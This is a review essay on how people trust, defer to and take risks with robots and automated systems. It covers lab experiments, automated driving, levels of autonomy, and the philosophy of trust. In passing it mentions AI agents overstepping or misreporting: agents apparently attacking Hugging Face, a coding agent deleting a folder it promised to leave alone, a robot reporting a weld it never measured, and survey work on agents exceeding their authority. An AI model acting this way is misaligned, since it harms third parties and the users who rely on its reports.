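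The bankers lent differently to the robot and the human runner, but they did not rate the robot as more able, benevolent or honest. In discussing the ratings, Alarcon and colleagues raise the possibility that the bankers did not see the robot as capable of betraying them. The robot also moved and talked on a desk near the participant, while the human runner was out of sight, so people may have been kinder to the partner they could see. Participants were split across three kinds of failure and two kinds of partner, which left only about seven in each group, and Alarcon and colleagues call their sample underpowered. The finding needs repeating before anyone concludes that people take more risks with robots.

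### Automated driving in the rain

In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) varied the danger instead of the partner. They put 40 people in a driving simulator with conditional automation, meaning that the car drives itself and the driver may do other things but must take over when necessary. The drivers could watch YouTube videos on a tablet. They rated their trust in the system eight times during each drive of about 15 minutes, on a scale from 1 to 7.

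On the low-risk drive, the weather was sunny and the car drove reliably. On the high-risk drive, it rained heavily, visibility was poor, and the car swerved slightly towards the lane marking four times. The researchers also told drivers that half their payment depended on how well this drive went, though everyone later received the full amount.

| | Low risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust (1–7) | 5.72 | 3.77 |
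| Manual takeovers per drive | 1.32 | 3.32 |
| Share of viewing time spent on the video | 42.5% | 27.4% |

Under high risk, drivers trusted the car less, took over more often and watched the road more. It is harder to say why, because the threat to their pay made a failure more costly and the swerves were also evidence that the car was more likely to fail. Drivers took over two more times on average in the high-risk drive, during which the car swerved four times, so the swerves alone could account for the extra takeovers. The drivers may have been reacting more to a less reliable car than to higher stakes.

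Everyone also completed the low-risk drive first. Ebinger and colleagues argue that this order should have worked against their result, because people tend to trust automation more as they use it. Their argument is reasonable, and the order is a smaller problem than the mixture of dangers.

On a third drive, the car twice swerved strongly into the next lane for about 20 seconds, either early or late in the drive. Trust fell immediately, by an average of 31% after an early failure and 35% after a late one, but this difference was not significant. In the early-failure group, trust was rising again 10 seconds after the second failure ended, and it eventually recovered fully. Trust took longer to recover than to fall, whereas drivers' attention to the road rose and fell equally quickly.

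### Why laboratories seldom impose real danger

Participants in the simulator could not be hurt and lost no pay. Ethics boards limit the risks researchers may impose on participants, and Wagner and colleagues suggest that this is why most trust experiments put only money at stake. In their experience, money often doesn't make people think about the risk. In their online mazes, people were 15.1% less likely to follow a robot in the first round when a simulated character's survival was at stake than when they could win a dollar.

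It is odd that people were more careful when an imaginary death was at stake than when real money was. Some players may have been acting out what they thought a sensible person would do in a fire. If so, the experiment measured their idea of prudence more than their response to danger.

In *Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots*, Salem, Lakatos and colleagues doubt that a truly risky experiment would win approval. They also consider it unethical to tell participants that a robot is unsafe, because this would cause stress. Even a real hazard might not feel dangerous to participants who know that a university is running the study, as the volunteers in the smoke-filled hallway did.

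That sense of safety can change what a sensible person does. In the trust fall where a fall is worth −18, the threshold is 80%. Suppose a participant is 90% sure that the experimenters have hidden a mat that would make a fall no worse than standing. A fall is then worth 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × (−18) = 3.6 on average, only 2.4 less than standing, and the threshold drops to 2.4/(6 + 2.4), or 29%. She can reasonably lean back even if she thinks her partner will probably drop her. A researcher who ignored her trust in the experimenters would mistake this for overtrust in her partner.

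Laboratory studies may therefore exaggerate how readily people take risks with unreliable machines, but they could also understate it. Wagner and colleagues cite research in which people in emergencies become passive and accept most instructions, so a frightened evacuee may follow a robot more readily than a calm volunteer would. The F-16 pilots and software developers described earlier face real stakes, but researchers who study people at work usually cannot vary the danger or decide who faces it.

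Wagner and colleagues describe an experiment in which a robot waited outside a locked dormitory and asked unsuspecting people to let it in. Groups did so about 70% of the time, and individuals did so about 80% of the time when the robot was disguised as a food delivery robot. Fifteen people identified it as a possible bomb threat, and 13 of them still let it in. Salem and colleagues think that people who don't know they are in an experiment could provide important evidence but that no ethics board would allow it, which may be too pessimistic given this experiment.

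### Risk to people who never chose it

If the robot had carried a bomb, it would have endangered everyone in the dormitory, including residents who had never seen it. In Salem and colleagues' experiment, the loss also fell on someone other than the participants. Participants arrived at a supposed friend's house for lunch, found the friend out, and met the friend's robot. It asked them to throw away the friend's unopened letters, pour orange juice into a plant and log in to the friend's laptop with a password it gave them. Most participants complied, even when the robot had already malfunctioned.

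When asked to explain their decisions, 26 of the 40 participants gave answers that Salem and colleagues classed as "autopilot mode", such as that they were just following instructions. Eight mentioned that they were in an experiment, and six expressed regret. In the story, participants risked the friend's property and privacy but hardly anything of their own, so they might have been more careful with their own letters.

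Companies that run software agents can also expose outsiders to risk. In its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI concluded that its agents had probably carried out a July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

A person who considers only her own losses will set the threshold too low when others could also lose. Suppose a supervisor gains 6 if a robot completes a repair and loses 24 if it fails. Handing over the repair is worthwhile for her if the robot succeeds more than 80% of the time. If the people working below the tank would also lose 270 from a failure, the total loss is 294 and the threshold rises to 98%. With a robot that succeeds 90% of the time, handing over the repair is worthwhile for her but not for the group as a whole. She may make this mistake even if she knows the robot's success rate exactly, because it comes from ignoring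 other people's losses rather than from overtrust.

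## Whether the behaviour shows trust

Watching a supervisor hand over a risky repair does not by itself show that she trusts the robot. Anyone who infers trust from behaviour is arguing roughly like this:

1. She deferred to the robot, gave up control over it or took a risk on it.
2. Trust explains this better than anything else does.
3. So she probably trusts the robot.

The second premise is the doubtful one, and how well it holds depends on how often people who do *not* trust the robot would act the same way. Suppose half the supervisors at a plant trust the robot, and 95% of that half act on its readings. If 30% of those who do not trust it also act on its readings, a supervisor who acts on a reading has a 0.95/(0.95 + 0.30) = 76% chance of trusting the robot. If the plant has no other gauge and 90% of those who do not trust the robot act on its readings, the chance is 51%, barely above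 the 50% chance before we saw her act.

### Other reasons for the same behaviour

People sometimes go along with a machine because they see no alternative. Weerawardhana, Akintunde and colleagues (2024), in *More Than Trust*, asked people why they would obey a robot they had never met, and took care not to ask whether they trusted it. They used three scenarios:

- A fire alarm sounds and a robot tells the person to follow it to the assembly point.
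- A robot asks for a driving licence or other ID and wants the person to put it on its back.
- A robot announces that a nearby cleaning robot has malfunctioned and asks the person to unplug its internet cable.

Of 50 people who answered online, 94% said they would follow the robot in the fire, but only 26% would hand over their ID and 32% would unplug the cable. A typical reason for following the robot was having nowhere else to go. One person wrote, "my only option is to follow".

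Weerawardhana and colleagues suggest that the volunteers in the 2016 evacuation experiment may also have felt they had no alternative, although they technically had a choice. That is possible, but those volunteers had recently come in through a doorway marked as an exit. A researcher could test the idea by pointing out a second way out just before people decide. If just as many follow the robot, the lack of an alternative was not their reason.

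The answers only describe what people think they would do, and they vary a lot with how the question is presented. In another of the team's pilot studies, where people watched the requests on video, 66% agreed to unplug the cable for a robot with a human-like upper body and 88% for a small box on wheels, compared with 32% of those who answered online. Some of the reasons people gave are also compatible with trust, such as being willing to "take a chance that the robot is part of the organisation".

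Busy people may use a machine they have doubts about. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) studied 17 US Army aviators who did four computer tasks at once, with automation available for each. The aviators could switch on the automation themselves or accept a prompt that appeared when their performance slipped. They accepted prompts more often when they felt busier, with an average workload rating of 20.8 where they accepted and 15.9 where they did not. To separate workload from trust, a researcher can make a second task harder while keeping the machine the same. If use rises but trust ratings do not change, workload rather than trust probably explains the extra use.

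Obedience and politeness are easier to test as explanations for deference. If the plant manager withdraws her instruction and supervisors still go by the robot's readings, they were not just obeying her. If people defer out of politeness, they should defer less when there is nobody to offend. In the drone experiments, people deferred to a plain text box nearly as often as to a humanoid, so politeness towards a human-like robot explains little of their deference.

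Smithson points out that people may overuse a system to avoid blame for bad outcomes, or underuse it to get credit for good ones. A supervisor who followed the robot can say it misread the weld if there is a leak. To test for this motive, a plant could tell some supervisors that they will answer for every outcome, and others that they must explain themselves only if they depart from the robot's reading. Supervisors who follow the robot because they trust it should do so in both groups. If far more people follow it in the second group, many of them are protecting themselves.

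Staying on a default setting can also look like a choice. *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) cites research in which people who could choose between levels of automation tended to pick one and stay with it. Researchers can randomise the starting setting, so that people with a preference will switch to the setting they want and only those who don't care will stay wherever they were put. Logs from coding agents have this problem now that automatic review is a default, because a developer who has it on may never have chosen it.

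Finally, people may believe that someone else guarantees their safety, as the evacuation volunteers may have believed of the university. Researchers can check this by changing the guarantor but not the robot. Weerawardhana and colleagues asked their online participants to imagine that a specialist, such as a security guard or a fire marshal, had deployed the robot. The share willing to hand over ID rose from 26% to 38%, and the share willing to unplug the cable rose from 32% to 44%. Each increase amounts to six more people out of 50. The same people answered both versions of each question, so some may have changed their answer because the second version seemed to invite it.

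### Do people who trust more depend more?

People who report more trust in machines depend on them only slightly more, which suggests that trust is not usually the reason for dependence. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed the studies that had measured both and found that the average correlation across people was quite low. Patton's dissertation, which reviewed the same question a year earlier, puts the correlation at about 0.15, so differences in trust account for about 2% of the differences in use.

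The aviators' results give even less reason to think the behaviour shows trust. The aviators filled in one questionnaire about their propensity to trust automation (trait trust) and another, after each of four trials, about their trust in the automation they had just used (state trust). Those with more trait trust also reported more state trust, but neither measure predicted how often they switched the automation on, how often they accepted a prompt, or how long they left the automation running.

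The task did matter. The aviators chose to use automation for managing resources in 59 of 68 trials and for tracking a target in 51, but for communications in only 25 and for system monitoring in 24. Ranes and colleagues conclude that context, rather than trust, drove their behaviour. However, trust may itself have varied by task. An aviator who trusted the automation to track targets but not to handle communications would have behaved in the same way, and the questionnaire would not have shown this because it gave only one overall score per trial.

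The aviators also used the automation about as much when it was 70% reliable as when it was 90% reliable. If they had been going by how well it worked, they should have used the better version more. They may not have noticed the difference, because each trial lasted only about five minutes.

Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, found a closer link. Students steered a ship on a screen to avoid hitting another. An automated aid recommended turning left, turning right or staying on course, and the students then had eight seconds to decide. They saw a score after each of 40 encounters, so they could learn how good the advice was. In the second experiment, half of them also saw how confident the aid was in each recommendation.

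If trust in a machine and use of it are jointly normal with correlation *r*, the chance that someone who uses the machine more than average also trusts it more than average is 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π, with the angle in radians.

| | People | Correlation | Chance that an above-average user has above-average trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average in Patton's review | 6 to 360 per study | 0.15 | 55% |
| Ships, first experiment | 72 | 0.45 | 65% |
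| Ships, second experiment, confidence shown | about 28 | 0.59 | 70% |
| Ships, second experiment, confidence not shown | about 28 | 0.67 | 73% |

With no correlation, the chance would be 50%, so an average of 0.15 barely improves on guessing. Even at 0.67, we would be wrong about more than a quarter of the heavy users. Pharmer and colleagues call their correlations relatively low, since most of the variation in whether students followed the advice remains unexplained. Patton's average already includes the 0.45 from their first experiment, which they published in 2021, so that experiment is not new evidence against the review.

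The students followed the aid more often when it was more reliable. They followed it in 80.6% of easy encounters, where it never erred, and in 64.3% of hard ones, where it erred about four times in ten. Pharmer and colleagues think its errors on hard problems lowered trust. But they asked about trust only once, at the end, so they could not check whether trust was lower on those problems. Some students may instead have seen that the advice was wrong.

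### Why the figures differ

Small samples produce erratic correlations. The highest in Patton's table, 0.71, comes from six people in one of Muir and Moray's pasteurisation experiments, and their work also produced a correlation of −0.16 from six people. With a sample of six, an observed 0.71 is compatible with a true value anywhere from −0.24 to 0.97. A study of 17 people would fail to detect a true correlation of 0.45 about half the time, and a researcher needs about 350 people to detect one of 0.15 reliably. The aviators' repeated trials reduce this problem a little for state trust but not for trait trust. Their result shows that any link was not very strong, but it doesn't rule one out.

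The ship experiments were also small, but if the true correlation were 0.15, a result of 0.59 would be unlikely to occur by chance. With 28 people, the true correlation probably lies between 0.28 and 0.79.

A correlation also shrinks when the people in a sample resemble one another, which statisticians call range restriction. If everyone trusts a machine about equally, trust can't explain why some use it more. Where the spread of trust in a sample is a fraction *u* of its spread in the population, a correlation of *r* falls to

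*ru*/√(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

so 0.6 becomes 0.35 when the spread halves. This may have happened with the aviators, who came from one profession and had all passed the same medical checks. Their state trust differed by a standard deviation of about 10 points on a scale running from 12 to 84, or 14% of its length. The students' differed by 2.1 and 2.4 points on a ten-point scale, or about 25%. The comparison is rough, because a total of twelve answers usually varies less, relative to its scale, than one answer does.

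The studies also measured different things under the same names. *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs* (Yamani, Long and colleagues, 2024) compared two trust questionnaires, including the one the aviators filled in after each trial, and found that they capture distinct attitudes. Pharmer and colleagues wrote their own five questions, one of which asked students whether they had followed the aid's advice. Someone who has just followed it 30 times has a reason to report trusting it, which would raise the correlation. "Compliance" meant following advice in the ship experiments, but for the aviators it meant switching automation on when prompted.

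The tasks may matter most. The students only had to decide whether to believe the aid. The aviators had to divide their attention between four jobs, and an aviator who can't keep up has a good reason to hand one to the automation whether or not she trusts it. Trust ratings should predict behaviour best when people have few other reasons for what they do, and the ship task comes closer to that.

We should also expect a low correlation if people weigh trust in the machine against confidence in themselves, as the plant operators did. In one of Lee and Moray's experiments, with 18 operators, the correlations between trust alone and use were slightly negative (−0.17 to −0.23). In Patton's own experiments, people managed a warehouse or looked for hostile ships, and they again used automation more where trust exceeded self-confidence.

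Evidence linking trust to behaviour is stronger when researchers change the machine than when they compare people. Patton and Wickens found that making automation more reliable raised both trust ratings and dependence, though trust rose twice as fast. Patton also cites studies in which trust statistically accounted for part of reliability's effect on dependence. These findings suggest that a group of operators who use a machine more after an upgrade probably also trust it more, but they are much weaker evidence of which of two operators trusts it more.

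Patton suggests that how closely people watch a machine may be the best behavioural measure of trust. People who trust a machine more tend to watch it less, with an average correlation of −0.31, but that average comes from three coefficients in two studies with 41 people in total.

### The faulty home robot

A comparison of two versions of one machine also produced the best-known case of people's behaviour not matching their reported trust. The home robot that asked visitors to throw away their host's letters worked properly for some visitors and made errors in front of others. Salem, Lakatos and colleagues found in *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* that the errors significantly affected how people perceived the robot. *Autonomy, Agency, and Trust*, a later position paper by Fallahi, Holthaus and colleagues that shares two authors with the original study, summarises the result as showing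 that the robot's performance strongly affected how much people said they trusted it but did not always change what they did.

The visitors may not have obeyed out of trust, since those who trusted the robot less did not obey it less. Many visitors said they were just following instructions, which is consistent with this reading.

But the experiment can be interpreted in other ways. With 40 people in two groups, it could have detected only a large difference. If 18 of 20 had obeyed the robot that worked properly and 13 of 20 the faulty one, the gap would not have been statistically significant (*p* = 0.13). The errors may also have made people think the robot was clumsy without making them doubt that it knew whether its owner wanted her letters thrown away.

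Fallahi and colleagues report a similar mismatch in their own experiment, in which 33 people met a humanoid robot. Participants were led to believe either that the robot was acting autonomously or that someone was controlling it remotely. This belief affected how sincere they thought the robot was, but did not consistently predict whether they behaved as if they trusted it.

### The objection that machines can only be relied on

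All of this leaves open that people do sometimes trust machines. Some philosophers and sociologists would deny even that, whatever the behaviour looks like:

1. Trust, unlike reliance, can be betrayed.
2. Only something with a will or commitments can betray anyone.
3. Machines have neither.
4. So people can only rely on machines.

The first premise is Baier's, and it fits the way we talk about friends. Most definitions of trust in research on machines mention vulnerability and uncertainty but not betrayal. A researcher who adopts one of these definitions can reject the premise, as long as she accepts that what she calls "trust" involves less than trust between friends.

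Wacquez, Zibetti and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?*, support the thicker notion of trust with a passage from the philosopher Lars Hertzberg. He wrote that when I rely on someone, I remain the judge of his actions, but when I trust him, I let him judge mine, and there cannot be particular respects in which I distrust him. By that standard, a supervisor who trusts the robot's gauge but not its software only relies on the robot. The standard seems too strict even for trust between people, since patients can trust a surgeon to operate on them without trusting the surgeon's tax advice.

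On the second premise, Wacquez and colleagues hold that betrayal requires both self-interest and an intention to harm, which is also too strong. A man who promised to keep a friend's secret betrays her if he lets it slip at a party, even though he gains nothing and means no harm. The premise is more plausible if breaking a commitment is enough for betrayal.

This makes the third premise harder to assess. A robot can disappoint its users by breaking down, and it has no interests to pursue at their expense. But a coding agent may write that it will leave a folder alone and then delete the folder. If this is a broken commitment, it is an odd one, since nobody can shame the agent or make it compensate anyone for the loss. Relatedly, Wacquez and colleagues think that people who trust each other can insist on how the other ought to behave, but that it would be incongruous to tell a robot, "Treat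 me the way I deserve to be treated!"

One reply accepts all three premises but holds that our trust is in the people who design and operate machines, much as Goldberg redirects the feeling of betrayal. These people have wills and commitments, so they can betray us. Wacquez and colleagues themselves note that robots come from institutions that people may or may not trust. The reply also fits the finding that the imagined backing of a fire marshal or security guard made some people more willing to obey. If it is right, the supervisor's behaviour may show trust in the manufacturer rather than in the robot.

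Another reply, from Nguyen, is that trust can be an unquestioning attitude, which people take towards ropes and pavements as well as friends. Wacquez and colleagues reach a similar view. They argue that robots don't meet the conditions for trust between people, and propose a broader notion of trust as a way of engaging with a situation without reflection and with little mental effort. They add that people can feel discomfort or a sense of rupture when a robot violates their expectations, much as they would with a person. Researchers have often shown this with scripted online videos, so it is uncertain how people react to a robot they live or work with.

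The objection also doesn't justify its step from what machines are to what people feel. Suppose a woman tells her secrets to a pen friend for years, then learns that a computer program wrote all the letters. She was mistaken about who wrote them, but she did trust her pen friend. Even if the three premises are true, they show at most that trust in machines is misplaced. People may still have that trust, and a study of behaviour is about whether they do.

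### Two ways of seeing a machine

Whether people see a machine as something like the pen friend depends on which "stance", in the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term, they take towards it. Someone who takes the *design stance* explains what a machine does by what its makers built it to do. They would say a robot stops at the edge of the tank because it has a sensor for edges. Someone who takes the *intentional stance* treats the machine as a roughly rational agent with beliefs and desires. They would say the robot stops because it thinks there is a drop ahead and doesn't want to fall. Dennett argued that the intentional stance predicts behaviour well, even for something as simple as a thermostat.

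Smithson uses the distinction to say when trust in a machine is appropriate. The design stance suits most dealings with machines, because people design them for a purpose. Trust based on this stance concerns whether the machine is dependable and will stick to that purpose. Such trust is inappropriate only if the trustor has badly misjudged the machine's reliability or misunderstood what it is for. Trust based on the intentional stance is likely to be inappropriate, because it credits the machine with good intentions.

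Smithson admits that the intentional stance is hard to give up, because it works and is practical when a machine is too complicated for its user to understand its design. This is a reason to distinguish assuming that a machine has goals from assuming that it cares about the user's goals. A chess player can predict a program's next move by assuming that it wants to win, without supposing that it wishes her well. Her predictions are sound and involve no misplaced trust. The mistake that worries Smithson comes with the second assumption.

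People can also mix the stances. Smithson describes users who regard the machine as a designed thing but look for trust or distrust in the "puppeteers" behind it. A worker whose robot colleague logs every break he takes may conclude that his employer distrusts him, without thinking that the robot has any opinion.

The supervisor's decision to refill the tank looks the same whether she sees the robot as a designed instrument or as a colleague. The difference is more likely to appear when something goes wrong. If she sees it as an instrument, a single misreading should lower her trust only as far as it changes her estimate of the error rate. If she sees it as a colleague, she may forgive an honest mistake but refuse to work with the robot again after finding that it reported a weld it had never measured. Smithson expects deception to do more lasting damage to trust than poor performance.

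### When behaviour is good evidence

Weerawardhana and colleagues argue that compliance indicates trust only if the person felt at risk and had a choice. Of their three scenarios, they think that only the request for ID met both conditions. The fire left people feeling that they had no choice, and the cable did not worry them much. The rival explanations suggest two further conditions, which makes four:

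- She has a real alternative, and knows it.
- She knows what she stands to lose if the machine fails.
- She disagrees with the machine, or has some reason to check it.
- Nobody has told her to comply.

Each condition makes it less likely that someone who doesn't trust the machine would go along with it anyway. Suppose a supervisor has a hand gauge and knows the consequences of a leak. Last month's photographs make her doubt the weld, and her manager has left the decision to her. If she still goes by the robot's reading, obedience and the lack of an alternative are poor explanations. She may still be in a hurry or hoping to shift the blame, so a researcher should also give her enough time and make her responsible for the result whether or not she follows the robot.

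The same conditions make her refusal harder to interpret. With a gauge within reach, even people who trust the robot may take a second measurement, because it takes little effort. Suppose again that half the supervisors trust the robot, and that in this situation 60% of those who trust it and 10% of those who don't would act on its reading without checking. The chance that a supervisor trusts the robot is then 0.60/(0.60 + 0.10) = 86% if she doesn't check, and still 0.40/(0.40 + 0.90) = 31% if she does.

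## How the behaviours change as machines become more autonomous

A supervisor can use a hand gauge to check any reading the robot gives her. If the plant replaces it with a robot that chooses which welds to inspect, repairs the corroded ones and reports at the end of the week, the new robot will have acted on each reading before she hears of it. She may trust the new robot as much as the old one, but her trust will show in different behaviour.

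### Levels of automation

In 1978, the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described ten levels of automation. At level 1, a person does everything, and at level 10, a computer decides and acts on its own, ignoring the person. In between, the computer may suggest one course of action (level 4), carry it out if the person approves (level 5), or give the person a limited time to veto it (level 6).

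In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens pointed out that one machine can have different levels of autonomy for different functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The old inspection robot gathered and analysed readings almost by itself but chose no repairs, so a single number would describe its autonomy poorly.

For road vehicles, the engineering society SAE defines six levels of automation, numbered 0 to 5. *Trust in automated vehicles* (Walker, Forster and colleagues, 2023) describes what the person must do at each level. Up to Level 2, the person is still driving and must supervise constantly, even if the car steers and keeps its distance at the same time. At Level 3, the car drives and the person may look away, but must take over when it signals. A Level 4 car needs no one to take over, but it drives itself only in certain places or conditions.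 A Level 5 car could drive wherever a trained driver could.

### What the three behaviours consist of

Four cases cover most of the range.

| The machine | Deference | Relinquished control | Risk-taking |
|---|---|---|---|
| advises | Acting on its advice against, or without, one's own view | None, since the person does the task | Acting on advice that may be wrong |
| acts after approval | Approving a step one doubts or has not judged | Carrying out the approved step | Letting that step go wrong |
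| acts unless stopped | Letting an action continue despite a doubt | Starting and steering, but not stopping | Losing whatever the machine damages before one can stop it |
| pursues a goal alone | Accepting its choice of means and its report | Choosing and ordering the steps | Losing whatever it can damage before it finishes |

In the top row, the supervisor decides about each weld separately. In the bottom row, she decides once, before the robot starts, and her decision has to cover every step it will take.

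Suppose a job has 50 steps and the robot makes a harmful mistake on 1% of them, independently. If the supervisor approves each step and catches nine mistakes in ten, about 5% of jobs will contain a mistake that she missed. If she leaves the robot alone, 39% will contain a mistake. The robot would have to make a mistake on only one step in 1,000 to do as well unsupervised. But if she catches just 14% of mistakes, roughly the share of testers who refused the planted command, 35% of supervised jobs will still contain one. Replacing 50 careless approvals with one careful decision about whether to leave the robot alone may then add little risk.

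Deference also becomes harder to observe. A supervisor who is told only that the tank is sound forms no opinion about the 50 welds, so there are no disagreements with the machine for a researcher to count. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) argue in *Babysitting AI Agents* that anyone who delegates a task to a software agent also gives it considerable discretion over how to do the task, because ordinary instructions leave much unspecified.

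The person may not notice when the machine uses this discretion badly. Mittal and colleagues showed 73 experienced users descriptions of ways agents fail the people they work for, such as overstepping their authority or misreporting what they did. The users judged the more severe failures harder to notice. These were only impressions, and people who had experienced a failure thought it easier to notice than people who only found it plausible. That difference could exist because some users experienced the failure without noticing it.

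As people lose control over a machine's individual steps, they can still control its goal and set limits. *The Journey or the Destination* (Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between delegating single actions ("turn left"), standard procedures ("search this area") and goals. A supervisor who gives the robot a goal can still forbid it to leave the tank or to weld without permission.

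People don't necessarily add safeguards when they stop directing each step. In the survey of 203 developers, Wu and colleagues compared the autonomy developers gave their coding agents in 11 activities with the safeguards they reported using, and found no significant link in any of the 110 comparisons. Developers who granted more autonomy were, however, more likely to approve actions without close review in 48 of 77 comparisons.

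The possible loss depends on what the machine can affect as well as on how independently it works. A surgical robot that waits for approval before every cut can still kill a patient, while a robot vacuum cleaner that works alone all day may at worst break a vase. Autonomy adds to the possible loss when it gives the machine more time or more ways to do damage before anyone intervenes. Limiting what the machine can affect can therefore make it reasonable to hand over a lot of control.

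### From driver assistance to a driverless taxi

A driver who uses a navigation system decides at every junction whether to follow it, and an observer who knows her usual route can see when she defers. In a car that steers and brakes for her at Level 2, she decides once to switch the system on, but she also has to keep deciding whether to intervene. She still trusts the system many times during a drive, but she now does so by not intervening. An observer can't easily tell whether she has judged that the car is driving well enough or is thinking about something else.

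At Level 3, she can stop making these small decisions until the car signals. In a driverless taxi, she decides to get in and chooses the destination. The shift from many decisions to one therefore describes the two ends of the range better than the middle, where the person no longer drives but must still watch.

Drivers may also decide to switch on a system because they view it more and more favourably. Walker and colleagues describe a study by Beggiato and colleagues (2015), in which 15 people drove a car with adaptive cruise control on real roads. This system keeps a set distance from the car ahead, but its sensors have limits, so the driver sometimes has to take over. The participants read about the system in the owner's manual, then drove the same route ten times over two months. Their trust rose steeply after the first drive, levelled off after the fifth and never fell substantially.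 Their understanding of the system no longer included limits they had read about but never encountered on the road.

The study was small and concerned a simple system, but the problem should be worse with more autonomy. A driver who watches a film at Level 3 sees little of how her car behaves, so she learns less from each trip. Walker and colleagues argue for measuring experience by the range of situations a driver has met rather than by distance, so someone who has covered 50,000 kilometres on motorways would still count as a beginner on a mountain road.

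They also argue that overtrust is the main danger at lower levels, where a driver may fail to supervise, and that undertrust matters more at Levels 4 and 5, where nobody has to take over and people may not use the vehicle. They base this expectation on reasoning and illustrate it with a schematic drawing instead of data. The argument is convincing about supervision, but a passenger may still get into a taxi because she believes it is safer than it is, and watching the road afterwards would not correct that mistake.

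The passenger's attention is therefore poor evidence of her trust. She has no duty to stay awake, and she may watch the road simply to enjoy the view. Her choices before the ride are more informative. A researcher could offer her a driverless taxi and an ordinary one at the same price and waiting time, or ask whether she would send her child alone in the driverless one. Her tenth choice would be better evidence than her first, because she might take a first ride out of curiosity.

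A crash can kill the person in the car whether she is driving at Level 2 or riding in a driverless taxi, but she can do less to prevent it in the taxi. An attentive Level 2 driver can reduce her risk by braking, while a passenger can at most ask the taxi to pull over, which doesn't help if it is about to hit something.

### Does autonomy raise or lower trust?

Findings differ on how a robot's autonomy affects people's trust in it. In *Effects of Perceived Robot Autonomy and Personal Differences on Trust*, Fallahi, Holthaus and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which trust tended to rise with a robot's autonomy, although unexpected behaviour by highly autonomous robots could severely reduce it. They also cite a study in which trust fell when robots did essential tasks without human supervision, and another, on clearing a table, in which a medium level of autonomy was best for developing trust.

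These results can all be right, because a more autonomous robot may look more capable, which raises trust, and also be harder to predict or correct, which lowers it. The balance would then depend on the task. People have little reason to fear a robot's independence while it clears plates, but more when it picks up a glass, which is easier to break.

In Fallahi and colleagues' own experiment, a person controlled the robot remotely in every session, so only participants' beliefs about its autonomy differed. Seventeen participants knew about the remote control. They saw the control room, and a controller came to adjust the robot before each task. The other 16 thought the robot was acting independently. The robot asked everyone to show identification, help feed a cat, play sudoku and dance.

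Among those who thought the robot was autonomous, 13 of 16 showed their ID, compared with 12 of 17 in the other group. Slightly fewer of them asked it for help with the sudoku (10 of 16, compared with 13 of 17). None of the differences in behaviour was significant, but the groups were so small that only a very large difference would have been. Given that 13 of 16 in the first group showed their ID, that difference would have been significant only if 7 or fewer of the other 17 had done so.

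Perceived sincerity was the only trust rating that differed significantly (6.36 for the supposedly autonomous robot, 5.16 for the other). This may be a fluke, because the researchers tested four aspects of trust, and four independent tests have a 19% chance of producing at least one "significant" result by luck. If the difference is real, it makes some sense, because the words of a robot operated by a person are not its own.

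People may find it hard to judge the performance of a swarm, in which many robots move as a group. In *Models of Trust in Human Control of Swarms with Varied Levels of Autonomy* (Nam, Walker and colleagues, 2019), people supervised a swarm searching for targets. The person directed the swarm, a search algorithm directed it, or the two shared control. People based their decisions more on the swarm's physical characteristics than on its performance, which they could not perceive clearly. This is a problem for any account in which trust depends on a machine's past performance, because people must be able to see that performance.

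Autonomy may also change what trust depends on. In the pasteurisation and juice plants, operators used the automatic controller when they trusted it more than themselves. Moray, Inagaki and Itoh (2000) did not find this pattern with a more automated system. Self-confidence may matter less when the machine leaves the operator fewer decisions.

### A robot that leaves the planned route

Giving a machine a goal lets it do things the person did not expect. Kox and colleagues tested how people react when it does. Each of 82 participants accompanied a four-legged robot on a virtual military mission to collect supplies from a helicopter. The robot had to lead the way by the fastest safe route.

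In training, the robot crossed a river by a bridge, as planned. On the actual mission, it left the planned route early because the riverbed had dried up, which participants could not yet see. The robot gave half of the participants regular updates and explained the detour, while for the other half it changed course in silence. The detour either brought the team to the supplies two minutes early or ended in quicksand, causing the mission to fail.

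Participants rated the robot's trustworthiness from 1 to 7. Just after the detour began, the average rating was about 5.2 with the explanation and 4.0 without it. By the end, the average was 1.6 points higher where the mission had succeeded than where it had failed. Kox and colleagues had expected the explanation to soften the effect of failure, but found no sign that it did. In the failed missions, the explanation was partly wrong, because the riverbed had not dried out fully.

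Participants may have lost trust in the silent robot because it disobeyed an order. The researchers had told them that it was crucial to keep strictly to the plan, which the team had agreed with the helicopter pilot. If the robot had been given only a destination, it would have had no plan to break, and its detour might have bothered people less.

The experiment also provides little evidence about trust behaviour. Participants had to stay close to the robot and could not take over, so even those who lost trust in it kept following it. The robot was equally autonomous for every participant, so the results concern how a robot uses its autonomy rather than how much it has.

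The set-up suggests a way to make deference observable again when the machine is goal-seeking. Participants had learned the route beforehand, so they had an expectation that the robot could violate. Researchers could similarly ask people in advance how they would do a task, let them watch the machine do it differently, and give them a way to stop it.

### Better routine work, worse recovery

A person who hands over control, even for good reasons, may be less able to take it back. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. With more automation, people and machines together performed better when the automation worked, and people's workload tended to fall. But people understood the situation less well and performed worse when the automation failed.

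The harm was most likely to appear when automation moved from analysing information to choosing actions. In the table above, that is roughly where the person no longer has to form her own judgement. A supervisor who uses the robot's analysis to pick a repair has to think about the weld, but she can avoid doing so if the robot picks the repair.

Bainbridge argues that automation deprives operators of the practice they need to recover when something goes wrong. An operator who seldom runs a process by hand loses skill at it, yet the abnormal conditions she must still handle demand more skill than routine operation did.

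This doesn't mean that less automation is better overall. Suppose automation gains 1 unit in every hour of routine work, but each failure loses 50 units more than it would with a practised operator. The automation is worth having if it fails less than once every 50 hours. If its makers improve it so that it fails only once every 500 hours, the extra loss per failure could grow tenfold through lost skill before the automation stopped being worth having.

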